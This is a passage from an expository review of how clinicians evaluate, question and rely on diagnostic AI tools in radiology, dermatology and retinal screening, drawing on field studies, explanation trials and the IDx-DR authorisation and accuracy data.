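The managers compared how the tools and their own radiologists reached an answer, looking for explanations. The bone age tool estimated a child's skeletal maturity from a hand X-ray. Hospitals use different reference atlases for this task, so the tool might have learned a different standard than the one Urbanside used. The ultrasound tool received two cropped images and none of the patient's other clinical information. Radiologists who read cases for the mammogram tool had not seen the patients' earlier images because the developers wanted a fair comparison with the software, although skipping those images would count as malpractice in ordinary practice.

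The managers then examined their own labels. They projected one of the tumour outlines on a screen, found patchy areas in it, and described very different ways of drawing the same tumour. A manager working on bone age admitted, "I have no idea how good we [experts] are."

Lebovitz and colleagues explain the problem as a gap between "know-what" and "know-how". Know-what is the explicit result, such as "malignant" or "bone age 11 years", and the tools had learned from this alone. Know-how is the largely tacit practice of reaching that result, which includes comparing old images, weighing the patient's history, ordering another scan and asking a colleague. Because radiologists often cannot find out whether a diagnosis was right, they judge each other's work largely by how it was done. A radiologist sued over a missed diagnosis can defend the work by showing that it followed accepted practice.

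This contrast explains why the labels were less reliable than they looked, but a tool could lack all of a radiologist's know-how and still give the right answer. The pilots cannot show how often the tools were wrong, because they relied on the same kind of label the managers had come to distrust. Some failures were obvious anyway, such as when the brain tumour tool included half of one patient's scalp in its outline. But when the bone age tool disagreed with two radiologists, it may have been the radiologists who were wrong.

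The managers still continued with three tools. They considered their existing way of measuring tumours so poor that almost anything would be an improvement. The chest tool only moved urgent cases up the queue, and a radiologist would still read every image. Its developer had labelled an enlarged heart "abnormal", a decision most users would never have known about. The managers changed the label to "normal", which altered how many cases went to the top of the queue.

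### Building an algorithm with clinicians

Urbanside's managers had to work backwards from finished tools. In *(De)troubling transparency*, Winter and Carusi (2022) studied a tool still in development at a British centre for pulmonary hypertension. In this rare and often fatal disease, blood pressure in the lungs is too high. About half of patients wait more than a year for a diagnosis, and the team developing the tool hoped to find them sooner by searching hospital records. Winter and Carusi interviewed a clinician, a data scientist and a biomedical scientist working on the algorithm, and observed the centre's weekly clinical meetings.

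The labels came from meetings at which specialists agreed on each patient's diagnosis. The team trusted these labels because it knew how the specialists worked. It was less sure of diagnosis codes from other hospitals, which had their own coding habits, so the clinician checked those codes with a colleague.

One early model performed so well that the data scientist became worried and asked the other two to look through its outputs. The data scientist didn't tell them how accurate it was, so that a more realistic version would not disappoint them later. The clinician knew that hospitals often enter the code for pulmonary hypertension just before they refer a patient to the centre, when somebody has already recognised the disease. A model with access to that code was therefore using a diagnosis that was already in the record.

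The team also had to decide when each patient's history should end. A prediction made the day before diagnosis would be useless, because the doctor would already suspect the disease. Ending the history many years earlier would make the task unrealistically hard, so the clinician and the data scientist had to agree on a date in between.

The clinician already knew about the coding habit but had no reason to mention it until the model produced a strange result. It could then be stated in one sentence, like the length of the lead in Collins's lasers. Some of the tacit knowledge behind an algorithm is probably of this kind, and joint development is a good way to bring it out.

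Winter and Carusi conclude that taking part in building the algorithm made it less opaque to the clinicians and easier for them to accept. The study had three interviewees and the team had not yet fully validated the system, so it cannot show whether the clinicians also became better at catching the algorithm's errors. People who help to build something may trust it too much. A doctor at another hospital would receive the finished algorithm without having helped to build it.

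### What documentation passes on

That doctor would have to rely on the documentation. Besides performance figures and a description of the training data, it may include the source of the labels and the kinds of case the developers excluded. *Healthsheet* (2022), a questionnaire for people who create health datasets, also has questions about how many people labelled the data, how experienced they were, what guidelines they followed and how they handled disagreement. The answers can prevent serious mistakes. Högberg and colleagues cite a case in which undocumented processing had made a public set of MRI scans artificially easy, and performance fell by 47% on newly collected scans.

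The labellers' doubts rarely reach the user, but they would be easy to pass on. In the pneumonia example, the developers would need to provide three columns of answers instead of one. The options that developers tried and rejected are harder to convey. A document about the pulmonary hypertension algorithm might state that the developers excluded certain codes. A reader would learn the rule, but probably not the habit of becoming suspicious when a model does too well.

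Users also develop a feel for when a tool fails. Anichini and colleagues interviewed radiologists who had used a mammography tool for about a year. The tool rated each examination on a scale up to 10 and often gave a 9 or 10 to breasts with scars from earlier surgery. The radiologists had learned to expect this and correct it.

Deciding whether a dense patch is scar tissue or a cancer growing back beside it takes skill at reading mammograms and often an examination of the breast. An instruction leaflet could warn in one line about false alarms near scars, but a radiologist would still have to make that judgement. The warning could also do harm if it led an inexperienced reader to dismiss every alarm near a scar.

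### Diagnosis as interpretation

In *Co-designing diagnosis*, Kudina and de Boer (2021) argue that nobody could remove human judgement from a diagnostic algorithm, because diagnosis is a form of interpretation. Following the philosopher Drew Leder, they compare diagnosis to reading several texts together: the patient's bodily signs, the patient's story, the findings of the examination, and the images and numbers from instruments. Each affects how the doctor understands the others. For example, a doctor may interpret a shadow on a chest X-ray differently once the patient mentions a recent fall.

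Kudina and de Boer also defend a kind of bias. They use the word in an older sense, taken from the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, for the expectations that anyone needs to start interpreting. A radiologist without expectations would not know where to look. But expectations can also cause radiologists to miss things, as in an experiment that Kudina and de Boer describe. Researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla into CT scans and asked 24 radiologists to search the scans for lung nodules. 83% of them failed to notice the gorilla, and most of those who missed it had looked straight at it.

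An algorithm's categories and labels also build in expectations of this sort. Kudina and de Boer therefore want doctors to treat the algorithm as a partner in a dialogue, comparing its suggestion with their own view and their colleagues' rather than acting on it directly. In some South Korean hospitals, groups of at least five doctors discussed a cancer system's treatment recommendations, and having its output on a shared screen made it easier for junior doctors to debate their seniors' ideas.

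Doctors can learn from a diagnostic algorithm. In a study of skin disease by Tschandl and colleagues, which Kudina and de Boer cite, a neural network used sun damage visible in the skin around a blemish, while doctors tended to look only at the blemish. After the researchers taught medical trainees to consider the surrounding skin, the trainees' accuracy on one condition rose from 32.5% to 47.3%.

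The comparison with a dialogue is limited because a colleague can answer a question, whereas the researchers had to analyse the skin network to find out what it was using. Human judgement is partly opaque too, as Kudina and de Boer point out, but a colleague who says "look at the left edge" gives the doctor something to check.

Doctors also have to judge when an algorithm's assumptions fit the patient. The assumption that tuberculosis is likely makes sense where the disease is common but is misleading in a hospital that rarely sees it.

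### Biopsies, outcomes and fuller records

A developer might argue that labels based on test results or later medical records would avoid most of these problems. A biopsy can show whether a lump was cancer, and later records can show whether a patient became ill. If the 200 contested X-rays had come with reliable test results for pneumonia, nobody would have needed to vote on them. A network trained on such results could also find what doctors miss, as the ECG network did.

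The two breast tools at Urbanside had labels of this kind, yet they were the two the managers couldn't decide on. Good labels had helped the developers build and test the tools, but the hospital had no reliable way to check them on its own patients. Waiting for those patients' outcomes would have taken at least a year, so the managers relied mostly on one radiologist's reading. When a tool and the radiologist disagreed, the managers often couldn't tell which was wrong.

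Biopsies also come from a selected group, because doctors take them when something looks suspicious. A cancer that everybody overlooked may therefore count as healthy tissue unless later records reveal it. Lebovitz and colleagues found little prospect of any further test that would establish bone age or the edge of a brain tumour. A biopsy also cannot determine how many false alarms a clinic should accept to find one more cancer.

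Fuller records would help with the disagreements that remain. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy separately for cases where experts agreed and cases where they disagreed. Högberg and colleagues go further and ask developers to build several sets of labels for the same task and compare the results. They accept that this means more work, and note that the field still has no standard way to describe the limits of a set of labels.

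A tool could then warn a physician that experts had often disagreed about similar images. An experienced reader would know to look again and might see which experts had been right, but a physician who had never learned to read such images would know only that the answer was in doubt.

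## Radiologists who questioned the AI and radiologists who could not

Even experienced radiologists can be unsure what to do when a program disagrees with them. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied this problem in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* at Urbanside, the hospital whose managers struggled to evaluate five AI tools. This time they looked at tools already in daily use in three departments: chest imaging, breast imaging and children's imaging. Over ten months from January 2019, they spent more than 500 hours watching 40 radiologists, took notes on over 1,000 cases and held 33 interviews. Because Urbanside is a teaching hospital, the radiologists often explained their reasoning aloud to students, so the researchers could record thoughts that usually go unspoken.

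All three tools used neural networks, had published accuracy figures close to radiologists' own, and produced results without explanations. In each department, the radiologists formed their own opinion before considering the tool's result. The two differed in most cases, which left the radiologists less certain. But only the chest radiologists regularly took the tool's results into account in their final reading.

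### Circles on a lung scan

A chest CT scan is a stack of thin cross-sections that the radiologist scrolls through, looking for nodules, small white spots that may be early cancers. Hundreds of harmless spots look much the same. A blood vessel, for example, can look like a nodule in a single slice. Scrolling up and down often shows which it is, because a vessel continues into the neighbouring slices and a nodule stops abruptly. Radiologists also change the contrast to help judge how dense a spot is, and they compare earlier scans. One radiologist was satisfied that a 3-millimetre nodule was benign because it had also measured 3 millimetres five years before.

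After this search, the radiologist clicked an icon and the tool circled the spots it classified as nodules. Sometimes it left out a nodule the radiologist had found. More often it circled places the radiologist had not reported, and the radiologist went back to each one, scrolling, changing the contrast and comparing old scans. One radiologist, whom the researchers call Dr T, found three unexpected circles, rejected one and added the other two to the report. Another, Dr F, quickly recognised two circles as bits of protruding bone.

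Lebovitz and colleagues call these "AI interrogation practices", the things experts do to relate the AI's claim to their own. The expert tries to understand the result, then settles the difference by overruling the tool, agreeing with it after reflection, or combining the two views. The name is slightly misleading because the radiologists could not question the tool and were really examining the lung again. They never learned why the program had circled a spot, but they could judge whether a nodule was there, much as a cardiologist can check a report of atrial fibrillation against the ECG trace.

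The chest radiologists thought the extra work was worthwhile, and one called the tool "mission-critical". When it failed to load one afternoon, Dr V messaged and then phoned a technician, read another case while waiting, scrolled through the scan several more times and reluctantly wrote the report without the tool. Lebovitz and colleagues present this as a sign of how important the tool had become. It could also be an early sign of dependence, although Dr V could still read the scan unaided and seems to have taken extra care over it.

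### Mammograms and hand X-rays

The breast radiologists each typically evaluated over 100 patients a day and spent less than three minutes on the average case. Their tool put a star on a suspected mass, a triangle on a suspicious calcification (a fleck of calcium) and a plus sign where it found both. It often marked tissue that the radiologist had already judged normal. Dr C could not see why it had marked some calcifications and not others that looked identical. The radiologists usually glanced at the marked place and moved on, which Dr G called "blowing it off". After years of such marks, most of them saw the tool as one more step in an overloaded day.

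Some of the dismissals had good reasons. Dr Z ignored the AI's mark on a mass because the mass was already visible in images from a couple of years earlier. Radiologists in the chest department also compared new scans with old ones, but they did so after seeing the AI's result, while Dr Z had done so before. So the two departments may differ less than the researchers' labels for them, "engaged" and "unengaged" augmentation, suggest.

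The breast radiologists could do even less when the tool left a spot unmarked. If the spot worried them, they did not think the missing mark justified canceling a biopsy. In one case, a radiologist called a patient back for more images of a spot the tool had not marked, and the new images looked benign. Trusting the tool might have spared the patient a second visit, but one case cannot show how many cancers radiologists would miss if they routinely trusted it this way.

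In the children's department, radiologists estimated bone age, which helps doctors decide whether to treat a slow-growing child with growth hormone. They compared an X-ray of the child's hand with a textbook that has one standard image for each year of age, and picked the closest match. The AI tool put its own estimate into the draft report, in years and months. The radiologist's and the tool's estimates roughly agreed in about a third of cases. Dr D judged one boy's bone age to be between 8 and 9, while the tool put it close to 10. Dr D checked the X-ray and textbook again, found nothing new and kept the first estimate. Dr R sometimes felt that the algorithm was wrong but could not say how, and added, "Or maybe I was off".

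Looking longer would not have helped much, because a single flat image has no slices to scroll through. The tool's answer was also harder to test. A radiologist can check a circle on a CT scan by looking for a nodule there, but "11 years 8 months" is a judgement about the whole hand, in finer steps than the textbook offers. The radiologists also did not know which bones the tool had relied on. Software existed that could highlight the parts of the X-ray that most influenced this algorithm, but Urbanside had not installed it.

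### What it takes to question a reading

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest three reasons why only the chest radiologists questioned their tool in this way: the tool reduced their uncertainty, they were under less time pressure than the breast radiologists, and CT scans gave them a lot to examine. Three departments are too few to show how much each reason mattered. The chest radiologists were also busy, so they were partly making time for a tool they valued.

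The breast radiologists had plenty of material, including eight images per patient, earlier mammograms and medical records, but very little time. Spending one more minute per patient to check the tool's marks properly would have added an hour and forty minutes to a day with 100 patients. Radiologists in the children's department would have spent any extra minutes looking at the same X-ray again.

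Radiologists in all three departments had their own opinions, which they needed in order to notice any disagreement with the AI. But the bone age cases show that an opinion is not enough when radiologists have nothing further to test it against. Hospitals often try to protect oversight by having doctors read the image before they see the AI's result. This is sensible, but it does not give doctors the time or evidence to settle a disagreement.

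Lebovitz and colleagues argue that when experts cannot relate the AI's claim to their own, having a human involved is close to automation. That would be true if radiologists accepted the tool's results without thinking, but the breast and pediatric radiologists at Urbanside mostly ignored them, so their patients got something close to an unaided reading. The arrangement would become automation if, for instance, tired radiologists began leaving the tool's bone age in the draft report.

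Lebovitz and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the patients' long-term outcomes, so their observations of radiologists at work cannot show which department made better diagnoses. Dr T may have found two early cancers by adding two nodules to the report, or may have sent a healthy patient for needless scans. The breast radiologists may have been right to ignore a tool that raised so many false alarms. The chest radiologists felt more confident after using theirs, but they may not have become more accurate. To find out, the hospital would have to follow patients whose reports changed because of a tool and patients whose radiologists dismissed its marks.

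### Whether explanations can help

An explanation of the AI's result might have given the bone age radiologists more to examine. Explanations from image-reading programs are usually either heat maps (also called saliency maps), which colour the parts of the image that most affected the result, or written descriptions of the findings that supposedly support it.

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023) gave 223 physicians eight chest X-rays, each with a suggested diagnosis. As a simple visual explanation, they added arrows to some of the X-rays to show where the problem was. Physicians in internal and emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays but have little formal training in reading them, were 5.7% more accurate with the arrows. Radiologists were 3.4% more accurate, a difference that could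 be due to chance.

However, every suggested diagnosis was correct, and Gaube and colleagues counted a physician as accurate for agreeing with it. A physician who always agreed without looking at the X-rays would have scored 100%. A radiologist, rather than a program, had also written the advice and placed the arrows. The experiment suggests that pointing to the right place helps non-specialists accept good advice, but it was not designed to test whether an explanation helps them reject bad advice.

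Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested how AI predictions affect clinicians' diagnoses, in a trial described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. They asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose the causes of patients' acute respiratory failure from chest X-rays and clinical notes. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and a patient could have more than one. Without AI, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. Predictions from an ordinary model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when shown with image-based explanations. Predictions from a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points.

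With explanations, the biased model still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points. That was 2.3 points better than without explanations, but the difference could be due to chance, with a plausible range from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. The explanations may have helped somewhat, but even a 7.2-point improvement would not have made up for the loss.

These explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, so a clinician who understood them could have seen that the model was relying on the wrong part of the image. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that "the clinician has to understand what the explanation is communicating". Clinicians may be no better at interpreting an explanation than at reading the X-ray itself.

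*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared heat maps with written explanations. The 85 participants were doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. They preferred the written explanations and thought the version with heat maps was less accurate, although all the versions were equally accurate. When the advice was wrong, they did 6.2% worse with a written explanation than with a heat map, and 7.3% worse than with both together.

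An explanation could have accurate details even when the diagnosis was wrong. For example, a program might correctly describe a shadow in the right lung but mistake it for pneumonia. Participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with wrong advice when it came with a written explanation like this than when it came with none. When the advice was wrong, explanations full of errors were more useful, because they could alert readers who knew enough about chest X-rays to notice the errors. Readings also took longer with explanations, averaging 36 seconds without one and 43 seconds with both kinds.

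A newer trial seems more encouraging. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI, and three groups saw advice from GPT-4, a language model that was already outdated when the results appeared. The first of these three saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, the second saw five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, and the third saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

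Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the model's reasoning helped radiologists recognise its mistakes. Their figures support this only in comparison with the list of five diagnoses. When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong answer about 30% of the time if they had seen its reasoning and 25% to 31% of the time if they had seen only a diagnosis. Those who had seen the list gave its first answer 63% to 80% of the time. This is also a reason for caution about Novotny and colleagues' recommendation to print several diagnoses on an ECG.

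The reasoning may have helped partly because it came with better answers. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it set out its reasoning and 75% when it did not. The benefit remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but it was no longer significant when Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where all three kinds of advice were right or all were wrong. GPT-4 made only four to seven mistakes in each format, too few to show much about how radiologists catch them. The radiologists also had no time limit, whereas someone reading 100 mammograms a day has limited time for each.

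Other studies give little reason to expect a large benefit from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, rates only eight studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, neurosurgeons reading brain MRI scans were 82.5% accurate alone, 87.7% accurate with an AI's prediction and 88.5% accurate when a heat map was added, though the gain from the heat map could be due to chance. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (2025) finds that explanations had less consistent effects than whether the AI was right and what clinicians already thought of AI.

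### Expertise in the skin clinic

Many clinicians who look for skin cancer also believe that using AI well takes expertise. For *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, Partridge, Gillespie and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 dermatologists, six general practitioners with an interest in skin cancer and seven melanographers, who photograph and screen patients' skin. Most worked in Australia or New Zealand, and 25 of the 30 had some experience with AI tools in clinics or research.

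One dermatologist had expected the tools to help beginners most but came to believe the opposite, because "you have to be quite good" to know when to follow the machine and when to ignore it. For example, a program that compares photographs of a mole over time may circle every small change, leaving the clinician to decide which changes matter. Another dermatologist said that the circles annoyed colleagues so much that they turned the AI off and compared the photographs themselves.

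Skin clinicians also have more than a photograph to go on. A melanographer listed some of what she learns by touching the skin and talking to the patient: whether a spot is rough, raised or soft, whether it itches or hurts, and how long it has been there. If a program calls a spot harmless, an experienced clinician can weigh that result against these details. A beginner can collect the same details but may not know how much weight to give each one.

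Experienced clinicians usually made their own assessment first, then used the AI to confirm it. One general practitioner involved in AI research examined every patient with a dermatoscope, a skin magnifier, before running any AI analysis, which keeps the first opinion independent. But Partridge and colleagues doubt how far such clinicians were collaborating with the AI, since many wanted reassurance more than information. Several liked it when the AI agreed with them, although such agreement can create false certainty.

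The clinicians thought that beginners had the most to gain from AI advice but were also the least able to notice when it was wrong. Suppose a general practitioner who judges 60% of suspicious moles correctly when working alone starts always following a program that is right 90% of the time. Accuracy rises to 90%, so patients are better off on average, but the practitioner catches none of the program's mistakes. A trial that measured only the combined accuracy of doctor and program would show the improvement but not the lack of oversight.

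Interviews cannot show whether experienced clinicians really catch more of an AI's errors. People who have spent years acquiring a skill have reason to think it matters, and these clinicians mostly worked in countries with very high rates of skin cancer, where they get an unusual amount of practice. Sánchez describes an experiment with mammograms in which wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists, though less than they misled beginners. Experience seems to give some protection, but not enough for a hospital to rely on it alone.

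The interviews give some indication of how reliance on AI develops. Three experienced melanographers worried that newer colleagues relied heavily on the AI, or could easily come to. One melanographer said she had relied on it most when she started and gradually less as she saw more skin and more diagnoses, though she still used it. Another worried about whether she would still have her clinical skills if the clinic stopped using the AI tomorrow.

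## Retinal screening without a physician's reading

A melanographer whose AI stopped working could still examine the patient's skin, but many primary care doctors would not be comfortable examining the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Diabetes can damage the retina's small blood vessels. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is a leading cause of blindness in working-age adults. It often causes no symptoms until it is severe, but treatment works best early, so guidelines recommend regular eye examinations. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that detects the disease from photographs without a physician's reading. It was the first autonomous diagnostic AI the agency had authorised in any field of medicine. The program is now called LumineticsCore, according to *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI*.

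### From four photographs to one sentence

An operator, who may never have photographed an eye before, takes two pictures of each eye. One is centred on the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the other on the macula, which provides sharp central vision. The clinic sends the pictures to the company's server, where software first checks their quality. If the quality is too low, the operator retakes them, using drops to widen the pupils if necessary. Separate detectors then look for typical signs of the disease, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels, bleeding and fatty deposits. Another algorithm combines the detectors' outputs into a single result.

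Within seconds, the clinic receives one of two results, according to ACP's *First AI device approved to detect diabetes-related eye problems* (2018). A positive result states that the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye care professional. A negative one states that the program found no disease beyond the mild stage and that the clinic should test the patient again in a year. If the photographs never reach the required quality, the clinic gets no diagnosis and should refer the patient.

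A doctor who doubts the result has little information for checking it, because the result does not list the signs that the detectors picked up and the source code is not public. The doctor does have the photographs, but Hanhart and Zohar describe the clinician as having "no means of checking the one against the other". That is true of a doctor who has never learned to read a fundus photograph, but ophthalmologists can make the comparison. In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) asked ophthalmologists to grade the same photographs that the program had analysed at a German diabetes hospital. The ophthalmologists judged the disease milder than the program had in 43.6% of cases and more severe in 0.9%. In primary care, then, the main obstacle to checking a result is a lack of skill in reading the photographs, and the program's opacity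 matters less.

The doctor could also repeat the test. The FDA's decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, describes 24 people who each went through the whole procedure ten times, with different operators and cameras. For 23 of them, every usable set of photographs gave the same result. This suggests that the program is consistent, but also that repeating the test would probably reproduce a wrong result. If the doctor doubts a negative result, the simplest option is to refer the patient anyway, if a specialist is available.

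### The trial and later results

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of IDx-DR at ten American primary care sites on people with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The operators had four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider, three-dimensional photographs of the same eyes and optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans, which show the retina in cross-section. Three expert readers graded the photographs, and their majority vote became the reference label.

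Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the program flagged 173 of them. It cleared 556 of the other 621. Statistical modelling gave the published figures of 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity. The program flagged all 16 people with the most advanced form of the disease. IDx, the manufacturer, paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and denied the company access to the results until the end.

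These figures compare well with ophthalmologists' results from looking directly into the eye. Abràmoff and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which ophthalmologists detected 33%, 34% and 73% of such disease, as judged by the same grading standard. OCT showed swelling at the centre of the retina in 19 people, but the expert readers could see it in the photographs of only six. IDx-DR flagged 16 of the 19, possibly because of other damage in the same eyes. A specialist who overruled the program after looking at the photographs would sometimes be wrong.

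Later studies report similar or better accuracy. *Diagnostic Accuracy of IDX-DR for Detecting Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ab Manan, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) combined 13 studies with 13,233 participants and found a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 91%. For AI retinal screening in general, *From validation to public health impact* (Chen and Chen, 2026) cites a review of 34 real-world studies with a pooled sensitivity of 94% and specificity of 89%. However, that review counted only photographs good enough to grade, which Chen and Chen warn can make a screening programme look better than it is.

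At the German hospital, only 555 of 875 patients (63.4%) received a diagnosis, compared with 96.1% in the American trial. Staff there did not use eye drops and could not retake photographs that the program had rejected. Patients who received a diagnosis were 46 years old on average, while those who did not were in their early sixties, partly because older people tend to have smaller pupils and more cataracts. The program's diagnoses were more severe than those from an ophthalmologist's examination in 41.0% of cases and milder in 4.8%. The version used in Germany reports four grades, so some of these disagreements would not have changed an American result.

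Taking the photographs requires skill. In the same study, the program could not analyse 46.9% of a medical student's cases on the first day, but it could analyse all of them by the fourth. After the student took a break of more than six months, the failure rate was 18.8%. The study covered only one student and 86 patients, so the exact figures mean little, but they suggest that a clinic can lose some of the program's benefit when its usual photographer leaves.

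Accuracy also depends on which definition of disease the researchers use. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a Dutch study in which IDx-DR's sensitivity for the same patients was 91% when specialists graded the photographs by one set of criteria and 68% when they used another.

### What a result means in two clinics

Suppose two clinics each screen 1,000 patients with IDx-DR, and its performance exactly matches the published trial figures. In one clinic, 10% of patients have more than mild retinopathy, compared with 25% in the other, where patients have had diabetes for longer.

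| | 10% have the disease | 25% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| With the disease, flagged | 87 | 218 |
| With the disease, cleared | 13 | 32 |
| Without the disease, flagged | 84 | 70 |
| Without the disease, cleared | 816 | 680 |
| Flags that are correct | 51% | 76% |
| Negative results that are correct | 98% | 96% |

A doctor in the first clinic should tell a flagged patient that the chance of disease is about even, and a doctor in the second should say it is about three in four. Negative results are more reassuring in the first clinic, where about one in 64 is wrong, compared with about one in 22 in the second.

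The positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, was 72.7% in the trial because 23.8% of the participants analysed had the disease. The researchers had recruited some people with poorly controlled blood sugar to get enough cases. A clinic where the disease is less common would overstate how often a flag is correct if it quoted the trial's figure to its patients. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (Hanhart, Celi and colleagues, 2026) reports values from 12% to 51% for screening populations in which 10% to 15% have the disease.

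A program with very high specificity can be right about most of the people it flags, even where disease is rare. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* reports a specificity of 99.7% for a different system, tested in Liberia. About five in seven of its flags were correct, although the other published figures imply that fewer than 1% of the people tested had the disease.

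A doctor can do this calculation without knowing how to read retinal images. The sensitivity and specificity are in the documentation, but the clinic has to find out how common the disease is among its own patients.

### Trusting the institutions and relying on the result

Hanhart and Zohar use retinal screening to distinguish trust from reliance. They write that we rely on a bridge but trust a colleague, who has made commitments and can break them. Following the philosopher Andrea Ferrario and colleagues, they define trust in a medical algorithm as relying on it while checking less closely whatever makes it reliable.

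Hanhart and Zohar think a doctor can have good reason to trust the company that developed a program, the regulator that authorised it and the hospital that bought it, because these institutions have obligations and can be held to account. But this trust does not by itself justify relying on the program's result for a particular patient. They think the typical mistake is to move from trusting the institutions to relying on the result without noticing.

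One example is a 58-year-old who has had type 2 diabetes for 15 years. IDx-DR returns a negative result from photographs that only just met the quality standard. The program has FDA authorisation, the hospital has bought it, and the trial is public. The young doctor looking after the patient still has to decide how much to rely on the result.

Hanhart and Zohar propose three competences for such cases. One, "calibrated reliance," is the ability to judge how much to rely on a result for a particular patient. It requires knowing the disease, where the program tends to fail, and how closely the patient resembles the people it was tested on. Suppose the 58-year-old mentions seeing floaters, small dark shapes that drift across the field of vision. The trial excluded people who reported floaters, so its figures do not cover this patient, and the doctor should refer the patient despite the negative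 result.

"Awareness of distributed epistemic labour" means knowing which parts of a diagnosis came from a person and which from a program. In an eye clinic, one program may outline the layers of the retina, another may grade the retinopathy and a third may draft the notes. The doctor who signs the final report should know which of these steps a person has checked.

"Vigilance towards confidence-masked uncertainty" concerns programs that report more confidence than their accuracy justifies. Doctors tend to slow down when they feel unsure. A program can report a probability of 0.94 even for a type of patient or camera on which it performs badly, and the high number removes the doctor's reason to hesitate. IDx-DR does not report a probability, but a plain "negative" could have the same effect.

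Much of this knowledge is explicit, which makes the proposal practical. Hanhart and Zohar suggest testing it by asking a trainee, for example, which population a program was validated on and whether a given patient belongs to it. Because the knowledge is explicit, a doctor could also acquire many of these competences without learning to read a retina, but would still be unable to tell whether a borderline photograph might contain subtle signs of disease. Hanhart and Zohar's argument is conceptual, and nobody has yet shown that doctors with these competences catch more errors.

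### When the doctor and the program agree

Hanhart and Zohar also argue that doctors should examine agreement with a program as carefully as disagreement. At Urbanside, a radiologist could be prompted to look again when a tool disagreed, but not when it agreed. Hanhart and Zohar infer that agreement can make a doctor more certain without giving better grounds for certainty, because the doctor still does not know how the program reached its answer.

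The warning is useful, but this explanation is not quite right, because two opaque sources can support each other if they tend to make different mistakes. Suppose 100 patients have retinopathy, the program misses 13 of them, and a doctor reading the same photographs misses 20. If their mistakes are unrelated, the doctor will also miss about 20% of the program's 13, or about three patients. Their agreement on a negative result is then strong evidence against retinopathy. But if both miss the faintest cases, the doctor's 20 may include all of the program's 13, so the second reading would catch none of them.

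A doctor cannot tell from a single case which situation applies. A hospital could find out by having doctors read the photographs before seeing the program's result, then checking both sets of readings against a fuller examination.

### Doctors have always relied on opaque sources

An obvious objection is that medicine has always worked this way. A family doctor who receives a radiologist's report cannot retrace the radiologist's reasoning, and the radiologist may not be able to either, as with the nipple shadow on the chest X-ray. According to Hanhart and Zohar, the philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that depending on experts in this way is a normal condition of knowledge, not a defect. They also describe a similar argument about AI by the education researchers Margaret Bearman and Rola Ajjawi, who hold that human expertise is about as untraceable as an algorithm's output, so trying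 to see inside the black box is a mistake and students should learn to work with opacity instead.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that a doctor can be justified in believing a result that nobody can trace if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They call this position computational reliabilism. They doubt that explanations can provide the same justification. If a second program produces a heat map to explain the first program's result, the doctor needs a reason to believe that the heat map is accurate, and the second program may be just as opaque.

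The evidence for reliability comes from outside the algorithm. Durán and Jongsma list four kinds: testing against known answers and real data, checks that the results are not a by-product of the model's simplifications, a record of successful and unsuccessful use, and expert judgement. IDx-DR does fairly well by these standards. It has been tested in a prospective trial and used for years, and it detects signs that eye doctors have recognised for generations. But the German and Dutch results show that its reliability also depends on the camera, operator, eye drops, patients and grading criteria. A clinic that changes any of these can't assume that the trial's figures still apply.

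Durán and Jongsma think that a doctor who is justified in believing an algorithm's result still has to decide what to do about it. Two doctors may both believe a reliable algorithm's prediction that a premature baby is at increased risk of a serious infection, but one may give antibiotics at once while the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. IDx-DR leaves less room for such a decision because its developers have already made part of it. Along with the diagnosis, its result includes an instruction to refer the patient or rescreen in a year.

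Hanhart and Zohar accept that human expertise is opaque, but they give three reasons why depending on an algorithm is different.

**Questioning and accountability.** A family doctor can telephone the radiologist, argue about the report and complain if it was careless, but cannot argue with IDx-DR. This difference matters most when the doctor can reach the colleague and knows enough to ask a good question. A doctor who gets results from a distant grading service may never speak to the grader. The difference in accountability is smaller for IDx-DR because its manufacturer accepts contractual liability for diagnostic errors. Hanhart, Celi and colleagues call this exceptional, and most companies leave the liability with physicians.

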